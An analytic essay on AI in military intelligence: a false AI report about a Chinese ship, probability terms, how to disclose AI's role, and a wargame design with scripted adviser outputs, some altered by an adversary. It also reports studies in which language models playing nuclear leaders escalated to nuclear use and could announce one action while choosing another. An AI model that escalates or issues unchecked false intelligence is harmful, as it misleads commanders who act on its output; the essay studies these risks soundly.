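The readers failed next, since according to CNN nobody examined the evidence until late. Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026) calls this a laundering of authority. People who read a chatbot's answer know they should be wary of it, but the next person receives a standard report that has passed through an analyst, and so has good reason to believe it.

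According to Chip.pl, people were involved throughout. They asked the question, sent the report, prepared the operation and stopped it at the last check. The usual demand for a "human in the loop" was therefore met at every stage, including those where the error got through.

Launching the aircraft before the final check may have been sensible, so it is weaker evidence of a breakdown than it seems. A commander who waits for certainty may lose the chance to intercept a moving ship, and aircraft can be recalled at any point before the irreversible step of boarding a Chinese ship. It matters more whether procedure required the final check or someone made it because they felt uneasy. If it was required, the military had a working last safeguard; otherwise, a different commander might have gone ahead with the boarding.

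The case also can't show how common such errors are. One source told CNN that it was not isolated, but people can only report errors that somebody caught. The case doesn't show that AI makes intelligence less reliable overall either, because human analysts misread manifests too and nobody has published a comparison.

Within two days, the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons called for inspectors general to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that their letter relied on press accounts and did not independently establish the failures. The senators argued that strong standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can prevent every AI error, just as none can prevent every human error, but a standard can require someone to check the evidence before an operation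 depends on it.

The letter also cited a February US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed nearly 200 children and adults. According to Report.az's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), CNN had reported that commanders ignored a warning that their intelligence was badly out of date. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a missed note that one target was a school.

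If these accounts are right, somebody at Minab had recorded the doubt, but it did not affect the decision. Clearer reports might have helped with the ship, but they would do little for a command that doesn't read or heed existing warnings. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI for analysing drone video, told the *Los Angeles Times* that there is no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a withered career field and that he could barely find people for it in 2017, so some commands may lack the staff to verify theirs.

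### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

The ship report circulated a few months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy" in January 2026. According to the Hindustan Times, the memo announcing it promised all three million of the department's military and civilian staff direct access to leading AI models, including for classified work. The strategy included projects to bring AI into battlefield management, intelligence and decision-making. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes another January statement, which said the department aimed to become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force". The department later said that in five months more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, and entered tens of millions of prompts.

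The officials behind this push argue that AI lets commanders decide faster, and that the United States must not fall behind China. But veteran intelligence officials told CNN, according to Ynetnews, that the technology increases pressure on analysts to produce and distribute intelligence quickly, and that younger analysts may be more inclined to trust it. US officials also said that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent instructions. The military and the agencies have no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations.

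This doesn't prove that the strategy caused the error, since the analyst might have used a chatbot anyway and nobody has said where the tool came from. But if the number of people producing AI-assisted reports grows faster than the number reviewing them, each report will get less scrutiny.

An October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, suggests that oversight is limited elsewhere in the department. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, KJZZ reports. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The division that helps teach the department's guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the survey covered weapons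 and tools in development, not analysts' everyday use of chatbots.

### Likelihood, confidence and sources

Intelligence agencies already have rules for telling readers how far to believe a judgement. American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, and British ones use a scale called the Probability Yardstick. Both attach approximate percentages to ordinary words.

| US term | Range | UK term | Range |
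|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The American and British scales for describing probability don't quite match. An American analyst can call a 40% chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more worrying.

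Analysts state their confidence separately from likelihood, usually as high, moderate or low. Confidence describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, not the chance of the event. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. She might also put the chance that a general has resigned at 50%, but with low confidence, because she has only one rumour for it and one against. Under Directive 203, an analyst must not put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

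A third set of rules covers sources. Directive 206 requires finished analysis to cite its sources and describe their quality. Directive 203 extends that description to data and methods, which should include a chatbot's contribution. But an analyst could follow the citation rules and still hide that contribution. In the invented example, the report can correctly cite the manifest for the pumps but have no source for the link between the pumps and enrichment. A reader who sees plenty of citations may assume they cover the whole claim. If the report also cites the chatbot's summary as a separate source, the reader will count the same evidence twice.

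### Why a model's score is neither a likelihood nor a confidence level

If an image-recognition tool labels a vehicle "missile launcher" with a score of 0.92, an analyst might write that the vehicle is "very likely" a launcher, because that term covers probabilities from 80% to 95%. That judgment could be badly wrong even if the developers tested the score honestly.

Suppose half of the vehicles in their test photographs were launchers and half were trucks, and 92% of the vehicles that the tool scored at about 0.92 were launchers. A 92% chance is odds of 11.5 to 1. The test began at even odds, so a score of about 0.92 multiplied the odds by 11.5. In the district the analyst is watching, only one in 50 vehicles of this size is a launcher, so the odds start at 1 to 49. Multiplying by 11.5 gives odds of 11.5 to 49, or a 19% chance. The right American term is then "very unlikely", even though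 the tool's score is the same.

The commander also usually wants to know things the image score doesn't measure, such as whether a missile battery is preparing to fire. That depends on where the crew is, what the unit has said on the radio and whether it has a reason to fire. A score for one vehicle in one photograph can't be used as the likelihood that the battery is preparing to fire.

The score also does not measure analytic confidence. The tool would give the same 0.92 to a photograph that was three weeks old, or to a wooden decoy that looked exactly like a launcher. An analyst who learned that decoys were common in the district should lower both her confidence and her estimate. If a reliable human source then reported launchers there, she could raise both again, although the score would still be 0.92.

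When a chatbot writes that it is "90% sure", the figure deserves even more caution. The model generated it as part of the text, and the analyst can't know how reliable it is unless somebody has compared such figures with the truth on similar questions.

### What British decision-makers wanted to know

In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) examined how analysts should present AI-based findings to ministers and senior officials. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the British government, and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the work from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute.

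The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise, in which 16 senior officials talked through their response to an invented threat to an election. The intelligence included outputs from a fictional but technically plausible classification system.

The officials scrutinised the AI-based findings much more than they would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and asked for corroboration from interpretable public or secret sources. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to explain why it had happened. They would have used its findings to start an investigation, but not as the sole basis for high-stakes action.

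Participants differed in how much technical detail they wanted. A minority wanted to know how the system had performed in the past and how its developers had trained and evaluated it. Others could do little with such information, and one "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, which excluded the rest from parts of it. Participants valued having an expert in the room to answer questions, and several wanted a formal scheme for approving models.

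The exercise doesn't show that senior officials would have caught the error about the Chinese ship. The officials in the exercise knew that AI had produced the findings, while the commanders in 2026 apparently did not until just before the operation. The exercise also had no second group that received the same findings without any mention of AI, so it can't show how much the mention changed the officials' reactions. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently when researchers are watching.

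Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the information about a model as it moves towards the decision-maker. An analyst would start with technical measures, such as error rates, and facts about the training data. She would reduce these to the model's accuracy and consistency in the past, and then to a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help her choose the likelihood term and write the statement of analytic confidence.

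Some simplification is unavoidable, because a minister with ten minutes can't interpret a set of error rates. But a single rating of past performance would be the same for the test photographs and for the district in the example, even though the chance of a launcher is 92% in the first case and 19% in the second. The rating also wouldn't fall if an adversary altered the data that morning. Hughes and colleagues excluded tampering from their study, along with operational and tactical decisions, and the study probably wouldn't have covered the decision to board a ship either.

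They made six recommendations:

- The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office sets standards for British analysts, should write guidance with standard wording for the limits of AI and a threshold for telling readers about it.
- Final assessments should stay readable for non-specialists, with technical detail available on request.
- The UK Intelligence Assessment Academy should find out what training analysts need.
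- Decision-makers and their staff should get basic briefings on AI and on how agencies test it.
- Experts should offer short, optional briefings just before high-stakes meetings where a decision depends heavily on AI.
- The government should create a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence, with each organisation responsible for approving particular uses.

The guidance on when to mention AI matters most, because several of the other recommendations depend on it. Nobody can arrange an expert briefing on an AI-based finding without knowing that AI produced it. In the United States, CNN's sources still described a lack of common rules for verification more than two years after Hughes and colleagues published their recommendations.

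### Whether to tell readers about AI

The argument for telling readers about the limits of the evidence predates AI. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on Iraqi weapons found that several key judgements did not properly reflect those limits. Sir John Chilcot's later inquiry into the Iraq war stressed that decision-makers must understand how robust their evidence is. When a judgement depends on an AI output, an error in that output may invalidate the whole assessment, and readers who don't know AI was used can't ask about it. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises a similar concern that AI used early in nuclear decision-making may create false confidence in what leaders learn later.

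There are also good reasons to doubt the value of telling readers about AI's role. Hughes and colleagues point out that the role may be so small that mentioning it would only overload a busy reader. Detail about a tool might also lead decision-makers to give its output more weight and neglect other sources. Or they might reject a sound finding because a different AI system has just failed in public. The extra scrutiny in the exercise suggests that this is a real risk. Most people the researchers consulted thought a final assessment seldom needs to say more than that AI played a part, because the analyst remains responsible for judging the tool's errors.

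That last argument assumes that the analyst has judged them. The ship report went wrong because its author had not judged them correctly and a reader couldn't tell. Responsibility gives an analyst a reason to check, but it doesn't show the commander whether the analyst did.

A general label such as "AI-assisted" wouldn't show it either. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of reports contain a serious error, and that the label appears on 95% of those and on 90% of sound reports, because nearly everyone uses AI for something. A reader who sees the label should raise their estimate of the chance of an error from 5% to only 5.3%. A label used only when a main judgement depends on an unchecked AI output might appear on 40% of faulty reports and 5% of sound ones. Seeing that label should raise the reader's estimate to 30%, which would justify a telephone call before anyone launches aircraft.

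The ship report would have received a general label for either the false identification or the formatting alone, so a commander might well have assumed that the label referred to the formatting. A sentence such as "A chatbot identified the cargo from the manifest, and no specialist has confirmed it" would have been harder to misread and would have shown the commander what to check.

This kind of label takes more work because the analyst has to track which claims came from AI. That is easy when she asks one question about one manifest, but much harder when she has passed a whole draft through a chatbot, which may have changed "may be" to "is" in a paragraph she wrote herself.

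## How to design a wargame with degraded AI

A label that identifies an unchecked claim might prompt a commander to call someone to check it, and a warning that identifies a corrupted feed might prompt an analyst to look for another source. Nobody knows how often either would work. An agency could find out by putting teams through a fictional crisis with an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong, and warning only some of the teams.

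### What each kind of game can establish

Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, sort wargames into three uses: teaching, exploration and analysis.

A teaching game is meant to change its players, and Appleget, Kline and Burks point out that this change is usually its only result. An officer who has sent troops to an empty valley because of a false AI report may well remember it. To find out whether she then checks AI reports more at work, researchers would have to test her later and compare her with colleagues who hadn't played.

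In an exploratory game, experienced people face an unfamiliar problem while others record what they do and say. Hughes and colleagues held an exercise of this kind with 16 senior British officials. These games can uncover a failure nobody had thought of, such as a commander who asks for a percentage and stops listening once he has one. They can't show how often that happens, or whether he would have behaved differently with a human adviser.

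An analytic game can answer those questions because the organisers run it many times, change one thing between groups, and assign players to the groups at random. Goldblum and Reddie complain that people often draw analytic conclusions from exploratory games, which usually take place once and have no control group. They also warn that the "white cell", the staff who decide what happens after each move, can push a game towards the result a sponsor wants.

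*Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025), from the US Naval War College, argues that wargames produce qualitative insight and that anyone who looks for quantitative rigour has misunderstood the method. The argument is strong for games about whole campaigns, where the outcome depends on thousands of guesses about weapons and enemy behaviour. It is weaker here, because counting the teams that repeat a false report requires no such guesses. The paper is also right that much of a game's value lies in what players say to each other, so the design below records that too.

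### The question, the groups and the players

Suppose the agency wants to know whether a warning that names a corrupted feed leads teams to accept fewer wrong outputs, and whether it also leads them to reject more right ones. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, suggests games that vary whether players have AI support at all, which would show whether the AI helps. In this game every team has an AI adviser, and the organisers assign teams at random to one of three groups:

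- a control group with a sound adviser and no warning;
- a group with a degraded adviser and no warning;
- a group with the same degraded adviser and a warning.

Comparing the two degraded groups shows what the warning does. The control group shows how teams treat an adviser that deserves their trust.

Each team has five players. Two analysts use the adviser, a collection officer orders checks, an operations officer writes plans, and a commander decides. Only the analysts see the adviser's screen, and the commander reads what they write. This copies the chain from an analyst's screen to an order, so the organisers can see who stops an error and who passes it on.

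The commander has to decide whether to reinforce a border town in an invented country. Real countries would make the stakes easier to grasp, but Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) warn in *Wargames as Data* that players tend to caricature them. An invented map doesn't fully prevent this. In SIGNAL, a game about nuclear escalation that some of them helped build, players treated the large country at the top of the board as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although the board had no such labels. The organisers should therefore test the map on a few people first.

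### The adviser's script

The adviser looks like a chatbot that cites its sources, but the organisers have written its outputs beforehand. Over three hours every team receives the same twelve outputs, in the same words and order. Only the evidence behind them differs. In the control group all twelve are true. In the two degraded groups eight are true, two are wrong by accident, and two are wrong because an adversary has altered the satellite imagery feed. Since the wording is identical, it can't explain any difference between the groups. Here are four of the twelve:

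| Output | Status in the degraded groups | What a check would find |
|---|---|---|
| "Forty fuel trucks crossed the river on Tuesday." | Right | The source confirms it |
| "The coastal battery has left its base." | Right, but contradicts last week's report | The source and a patrol confirm it |
| "The general has cancelled all leave." | Wrong by accident, through a mistranslation | A linguist who reads the original finds that he extended it |
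| "The northern airfield is empty." | Wrong by the adversary's design | The altered photograph agrees, but a patrol sees aircraft |

The game includes the surprising but true output about the battery because otherwise a team could get a perfect score by rejecting anything unexpected. The organisers should ask people outside the game to rate how plausible each output sounds, and make the right and wrong ones about equally plausible.

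The accidental and planted errors test different habits. Analysts can catch the mistranslation by reading the original, but they need a source outside the imagery feed to catch the false report about the airfield.

Checking an AI output must use up something the team needs, such as game time. If each check takes ten minutes and a team has time for only four, it has to choose which outputs to check, as analysts do at work. If checks took no time, the teams would check everything, and the organisers would learn little about the teams' trust in the AI.

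The warned group reads that an adversary may have altered the satellite imagery since Monday, that the translation tool does not use this feed, and that patrols can check a site independently. The other groups get a notice of the same length about something harmless, such as a change to the map software. Without that notice, the warned teams might do better just because they were interrupted.

The script also has to work whatever the players decide. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a game about a crisis between the United States and China in which teams recommended how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the next move the president used it regardless of their advice, so every team faced the same accident. The border game can likewise have a higher headquarters overrule a team.

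Such scripting makes players' decisions matter less, and Reddie and colleagues warn that players may lose interest as a result. They describe a "trilemma" in which designers trade off a game's usefulness for analysis, its realism and its ability to engage players. A reasonable compromise is to let each decision change the casualties and supplies that the team sees, but not the adviser's next output.

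### What the organisers record

For each output the organisers need:

- each analyst's judgement before and after seeing it, as a probability;
- the sources that players opened and the checks they ordered;
- the time between the output and the team's report;
- the wording of the claim at each step towards the commander;
- the commander's decision;
- each player's reasons, in writing, after the game ends.

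The first item gives the switch and reliance rates defined earlier. Asking for a first judgement can itself reduce over-reliance, so the organisers should ask for one on only a random half of the outputs to measure the effect.

The designers should also choose the main result to measure before the first game. Here, that result is whether the commander's final order relies on the false report about the airfield. If they chose afterwards, they could pick whichever of a dozen measures made the warning look best.

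Players write down the reasons for their decisions before they discuss the game, because once they have talked they may adopt the most senior person's account. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) calls the debrief after a game "analytically essential", since players can then explain the logic of their decisions. Two teams might both reject the false report, one because a patrol had seen aircraft and the other because its commander dislikes chatbots. They would get the same score, but only the first team would have found out that the report was false.

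### How many teams the game needs

Suppose the organisers expect 40% of unwarned teams to accept the false report, and want to be able to detect a fall to 20% among warned teams. By convention they accept a 5% chance of announcing an effect when the warning does nothing, and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of teams needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

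where p₁ is 0.4 and p₂ is 0.2. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and 80%. The result is 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04 = 78.4, or 79 teams in each group. With five players per team, the two degraded groups need 790 people. A control group of the same size would bring the total to 1,185, though it could be smaller because the main comparison doesn't use it.

| Fall in acceptance | Teams in each group | Players in the two groups |
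|---|---|---|
| 40% to 30% | about 350 | about 3,500 |
| 40% to 20% | 79 | 790 |
| 40% to 10% | 29 | 290 |

The calculation counts teams because the five people in a team confer and make one decision. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk describe Global 21, a US Naval War College game with more than 700 participants over nine 20-hour days. That is nearly enough people for the two degraded groups, but they were all playing the same game, so Global 21 would count as one observation in this calculation.

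Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams. With two groups of 24 teams, the border game would have only about a one in three chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20%, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that the warning doesn't work.

The organisers can recruit fewer players if they count both planted errors, but they can't halve the number, because a team that accepts one error is more likely to accept the other. If the correlation between a team's two answers is 0.3, the pair gives about as much information as 1.5 independent answers. About 51 teams in each group would then be enough, or 510 players.

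Detecting the harm that a warning does may take far more teams. Li and colleagues found that the share of correct outputs rejected rose from 73% to 80%. Detecting a rise that small would take about 570 teams per group if each team judged one correct output. With all eight correct outputs counted, and the same correlation of 0.3, it would still take more than 200 teams per group. Even an agency that found 790 players could therefore show that its warning works but fail to detect that it also makes teams reject good intelligence.

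### What smaller games can still do

Ten teams are enough to find a common failure. If 20% of all teams would accept the false report, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will. The organisers can then trace who read the report, which check the team skipped and why the commander didn't ask about it. Even one case shows that the agency's procedures can let the error through, which may be reason enough to change them.

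Ten games in which the team refuses the report are less informative. If a quarter of all teams would accept it, ten teams would still all refuse it about 6% of the time.

A staff college could build up a large sample slowly, since ten courses of 16 teams each would supply 160 teams. The game would have to stay the same throughout. Goldblum and Reddie note that organisers often change a series of games between runs, which prevents comparison. Students would also have to keep the planted errors secret from the next course.

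Designers could also test analysts individually. The same calculation then requires 158 people instead of 790. This would show whether the warning changes what an analyst writes, but not whether a commander or planner would have caught her mistake.

### Language models as players

Language models could play thousands of games in the time it takes to assemble ten human teams. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) prompted an exchange that year about whether the results of such games would apply to people.

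Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 21 games and 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that conceded something. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and 76% of games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack.

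Panda and Reddie find the study thoughtful but call it a "category error" to treat such games as wargaming. They see wargames as a way to study human judgement, and games between language models as a source of data on the models. They think the models escalate because writing on nuclear strategy covers threats much more than backing down.

A group that replied to the essay, also in War on the Rocks, offered another explanation. The group had models play two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. The models avoided war when they set their own aims, and again when one side received extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the group told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The group therefore suspects that the aims written into a game cause the escalation, but it ran each version only a few times and admits that it can't tell the explanations apart.

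Payne's results give some support to both sides. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, so the set-up mattered a lot. But Claude typically escalated to about the same peak with or without a deadline, so the set-up can't be the whole explanation. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that the two effects can't be fully separated.

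The group agrees with Panda and Reddie that games between models reveal much more about models than about how people would fight. It wants the definition of a wargame to cover any decision-maker, including a machine, because future decisions may come from people and AI together. It also calls for controls, many runs and calibration against something outside the model. Running one model a thousand times doesn't remove its bias, so the result can be precise but wrong. Payne similarly says that simulations with AI are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning.

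Lamparth and colleagues made such a comparison by having three older OpenAI models simulate whole teams in the game their 214 experts had played. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but GPT-4 matched them on only 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The simulated players agreed with each other too readily, and it made no significant difference whether they were described as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Newer models may imitate people better, but finding out would require comparing them with human teams.

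Simulated players can't replace the 158 human teams in a game about trust, because the agency wants to measure human trust. They could still be useful in rehearsal. A hundred simulated games might reveal that an output is ambiguous, or that one phrase in the commander's orders drives every decision, before any of the scarce analysts play.

### Why players may behave differently at work

People who join a game about AI expect the AI to fail. If they therefore check every output, perhaps only 10% of unwarned teams will accept the false report, and a warning can't reduce that share much further. The organisers can gauge this suspicion in the control group, whose adviser is always right. If those teams also refuse many outputs, suspicion has lowered acceptance in every group. The organisers can reduce suspicion by recruiting players for a game about crisis planning, with the adviser as one source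 among several, and explaining the real purpose afterwards. An ethics board should first approve hiding the purpose from players.

Players may also treat the game as a contest against the software. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar worry that players who face an algorithm instead of a human opponent will try to "beat the machine". Scoring teams on how well they defend the town, rather than on how many errors they catch, should make this less tempting.

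Reddie and colleagues observe that the consequences in a game matter only as much as the players care about them, and bored players may make almost random choices. The War on the Rocks article adds that games bias players strongly towards action, so a player may welcome a report that justifies moving troops and doubt a report of no threat. The planted errors should therefore include both a false threat and a false all-clear, which here is the report of an empty airfield.

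Most agencies can't spare hundreds of analysts for an afternoon, and students aren't a safe substitute. In the aircraft-identification test described earlier, West Point cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as members of the public did. The organisers could run the full game with officers in training and a much smaller version with working analysts. If the analysts behave very differently, the officers' results are a poor guide to how analysts would behave. Similar results would be encouraging, though a test with so few analysts can't rule out a moderate difference.

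The scripted adviser can't answer questions freely, and a larger sample won't fix that. An analyst who doubts a real chatbot can ask it to justify its claim that the airfield is empty, and the reply may expose the error or dispel her doubts. The organisers can write answers to the most likely questions, but the adviser will have to decline the rest, and players will notice. A live language model would allow a real conversation, but then each team would see different outputs. It makes sense to run the main comparison with the script, then give a live model the same altered photographs in a few extra games to see whether conversation changes the results much.

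### Keeping the false reports out of live systems

Before the first game, the organisers will have produced false intelligence reports that look real. An accident in 1979 shows what can happen when such material gets outside the exercise.

On 9 November that year, a simulated attack by more than 200 submarine-launched missiles appeared on the live missile-warning display of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. According to the U.S. Space Force, the simulation was meant to run on an offline backup system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote in an account for the president, forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), that air-defence aircraft and an airborne command post took off, but that nobody raised the alert level of the nuclear forces.

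Officers at two other command posts noticed within a minute that something was wrong, because they also received data directly from the sensors. The simulation had affected one display but hadn't reached these separate feeds. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. Brown wrote that officials judged the warning false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

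Brown told the president that nobody would again connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned. That rule depended on people following it, and investigators never established the exact cause of the failure. Hartinger (1980), who commanded NORAD, reported that they could not reproduce it and left open whether a person, a computer or both were responsible. NORAD then moved its testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Physical separation protects against both human and computer error, so it was probably the better remedy.

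Test data can also cause a false alarm if it uses the same format as real data. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that NORAD used to check its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In June 1980 a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD then switched to a format that couldn't be mistaken for an attack warning. The reports in the border game need to look real to players, but they can use a file type that live systems reject.

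AI tools create new ways for exercise data to leak out of a wargame. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes a response. If the exercise label is lost, an officer sees three consistent documents about an event that never happened. The article recommends labels that survive copying and summarising, and exercise logins that expire and can't authorise real operations.

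The border game needs those precautions more than most exercises because its organisers plant false documents where an AI tool can find them. They should run it on a separate network, keep a list of every planted file, and afterwards delete the files from the original folder, search indexes and backups. Before players arrive, they should also remove the label from a harmless test report, try to send it to a live system, and postpone the game if it gets through.

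## What wargames have shown about trust in uncertain systems

A limited search found no published wargame that randomly assigned experienced analysts to receive either compromised or sound AI outputs. Defence agencies may have run such games and kept the results secret. The closest published game is probably the one by Lamparth and colleagues, in which national security experts advised on the use of an AI weapon. Teams told that the weapon was very accurate made much the same recommendations as teams told that it was much less accurate. But nobody in that game received advice from an AI, so it can't show whether the experts would have caught a false output.

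Other games have tested other parts of the problem, and their results are easy to overinterpret. Suppose a team says after a game that it didn't trust its AI adviser, but the records show that it followed nine of the adviser's ten suggestions, including the only wrong one. The team distrusted the adviser, but it also relied on it heavily and failed to notice its error.

### A warning that the enemy could disable a system

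*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame to test what people do when they learn that an enemy may have compromised a system they depend on. The system was a nuclear command network, which carries warnings to leaders and launch orders to the forces. The 580 players, in 115 teams, took part at places including the US Naval War College, Harvard and Stanford. More than half had at least 15 years' professional experience, though only about one in six was a nuclear expert.

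Each team played the cabinet of "Our State" and wrote a plan for each of two scenarios. In the first, a nuclear-armed neighbour called "Other State" incited an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces. The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams learned that Other State had a cyber weapon that could stop them from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time, and that it was unclear how to fix the weakness. Some learned that they had such a weapon. A third group had both the weakness and the weapon, and a fourth had neither.

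| Condition | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used their cyber weapon, first scenario | Used their cyber weapon, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28% | – | – | 0% |
| Weakness only | 28% | – | – | 0% |
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Both | 38% | about 22% | 92% | 11% |

In the game, no team without a cyber weapon of its own used nuclear weapons, and no team gave the risk of losing control of them as a reason for using them in its plan. These results lend little support to strategists' long-standing worry that leaders who might lose control of their nuclear weapons would use them early.

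Many players said the weakness had made them more cautious. In the teams that had only the weakness, 60% said it had led to restraint with nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 48% said so in the second. One player explained that they "thought NC3 [the command network] might be compromised".

That caution is harder to find in what the teams did. Teams with neither the weakness nor the weapon went on nuclear alert just as often as the vulnerable teams in the first scenario, and they never used nuclear weapons either. The vulnerable teams were the least likely of the four groups to go on alert in the second scenario, which is some evidence of restraint. But a player who is asked why she held back may mention the weakness even if she would have held back anyway. Without the comparison group, the survey answers would have made the warning look much more effective than it was.

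The warning may have had a clearer effect on teams that also had a cyber weapon. In the first scenario, they used it about half as often as teams that had the weapon and no weakness, but in the second they used it slightly more often. One team reasoned that its own network was probably compromised already, so it should attack the enemy's network to buy time. Knowing about the weakness may therefore have made players careful in a mild crisis and hasty in a severe one. With fewer than 30 teams in a typical group, though, both differences could be due to chance.

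The firmest result comes from the second scenario, where about nine teams used nuclear weapons, all of them from the half that had a cyber weapon. If the cyber weapon made no difference, the chance of this would be well below 1%. Schneider and her co-authors blame players' overconfidence in their own weapon. They note that the briefing described the cyber weapon and the weakness in nearly identical words, yet players tended to play up the weapon and play down the weakness.

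Heavy use of the weapon doesn't prove overconfidence, because the briefing gave it a "high probability of success" and a doubtful team might still have thought it worth trying. The plans of teams without the weapon are better evidence. The organisers had told these teams in a handout that they had no access to Other State's network, but in the second scenario just over 30% of them believed they could attack it and included an attack in their plans.

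Some vulnerable teams also responded to their distrust of the network with riskier arrangements, such as giving junior commanders launch authority or planning to automate the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if an attack on the network succeeded, even if nobody had fired a nuclear weapon at them. Schneider and colleagues regard this as the most worrying effect of the weakness, because it makes an accidental launch more likely. An agency that warns analysts about a corrupted feed should find out what they will use instead, since the replacement could be worse.

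The game provides little evidence about trust in AI outputs. The weakness could have cut the teams off from their weapons but would not have fed them false information, so they had no outputs to check for errors. The researchers also chose a worst case, acknowledging that a single cyber attack could hardly disable a whole command network unless the network was highly centralised and had few backups. Schneider (2026) has since argued that such centralisation can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

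### Information about how good an AI is

The game by Lamparth and colleagues did involve AI. The 214 experts played senior US officials advising the president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where small Chinese militia vessels were crowding an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. The US navy had just installed an AI defence system that could choose targets and fire by itself, or choose targets and leave the firing to a person. Each team recommended how the navy should use the system, and could also recommend that people both choose the targets and decide when to fire.

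The organisers randomly varied two facts in the briefing. Some teams read that the system had assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time in testing, and others read 95–99%. Some read that the crew had trained on it thoroughly, and others that most of the crew had received only basic instruction. Neither fact had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended.

That is surprising, because the weaker system would misjudge 15 to 30 threats in every 100 and the better one 1 to 5. The game may have been too small. With about 24 teams in each group, it was likely to detect only a very large difference, such as a rise from 30% to 70% in the share of teams choosing automatic fire. The teams may also have had good reasons to ignore the figure. A team that wants a person to make every decision to fire, because a mistake could start a war with China, may not care much whether the machine is right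 80% or 97% of the time.

The result still gives some reason to doubt the common proposal to show a tool's accuracy on the screen and expect users to adjust their trust. Other evidence is mixed. In the aircraft-identification test by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets paid attention to whether an adviser had been extensively tested, but members of the public did not.

In the second half of the game, there was a scripted accident in which the AI system fired on the militia vessels and killed Chinese crew members. This was a good opportunity to measure how much trust the players lost, but they could only choose responses such as diplomacy, sanctions and military action, and could not switch the system off or restrict it. The teams' choices did depend on whether China then seemed intent on taking control of the seas around Taiwan or on keeping things as they were. The game could therefore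 detect a strong influence, but its second half measured how players reacted to China rather than to the AI's failure.

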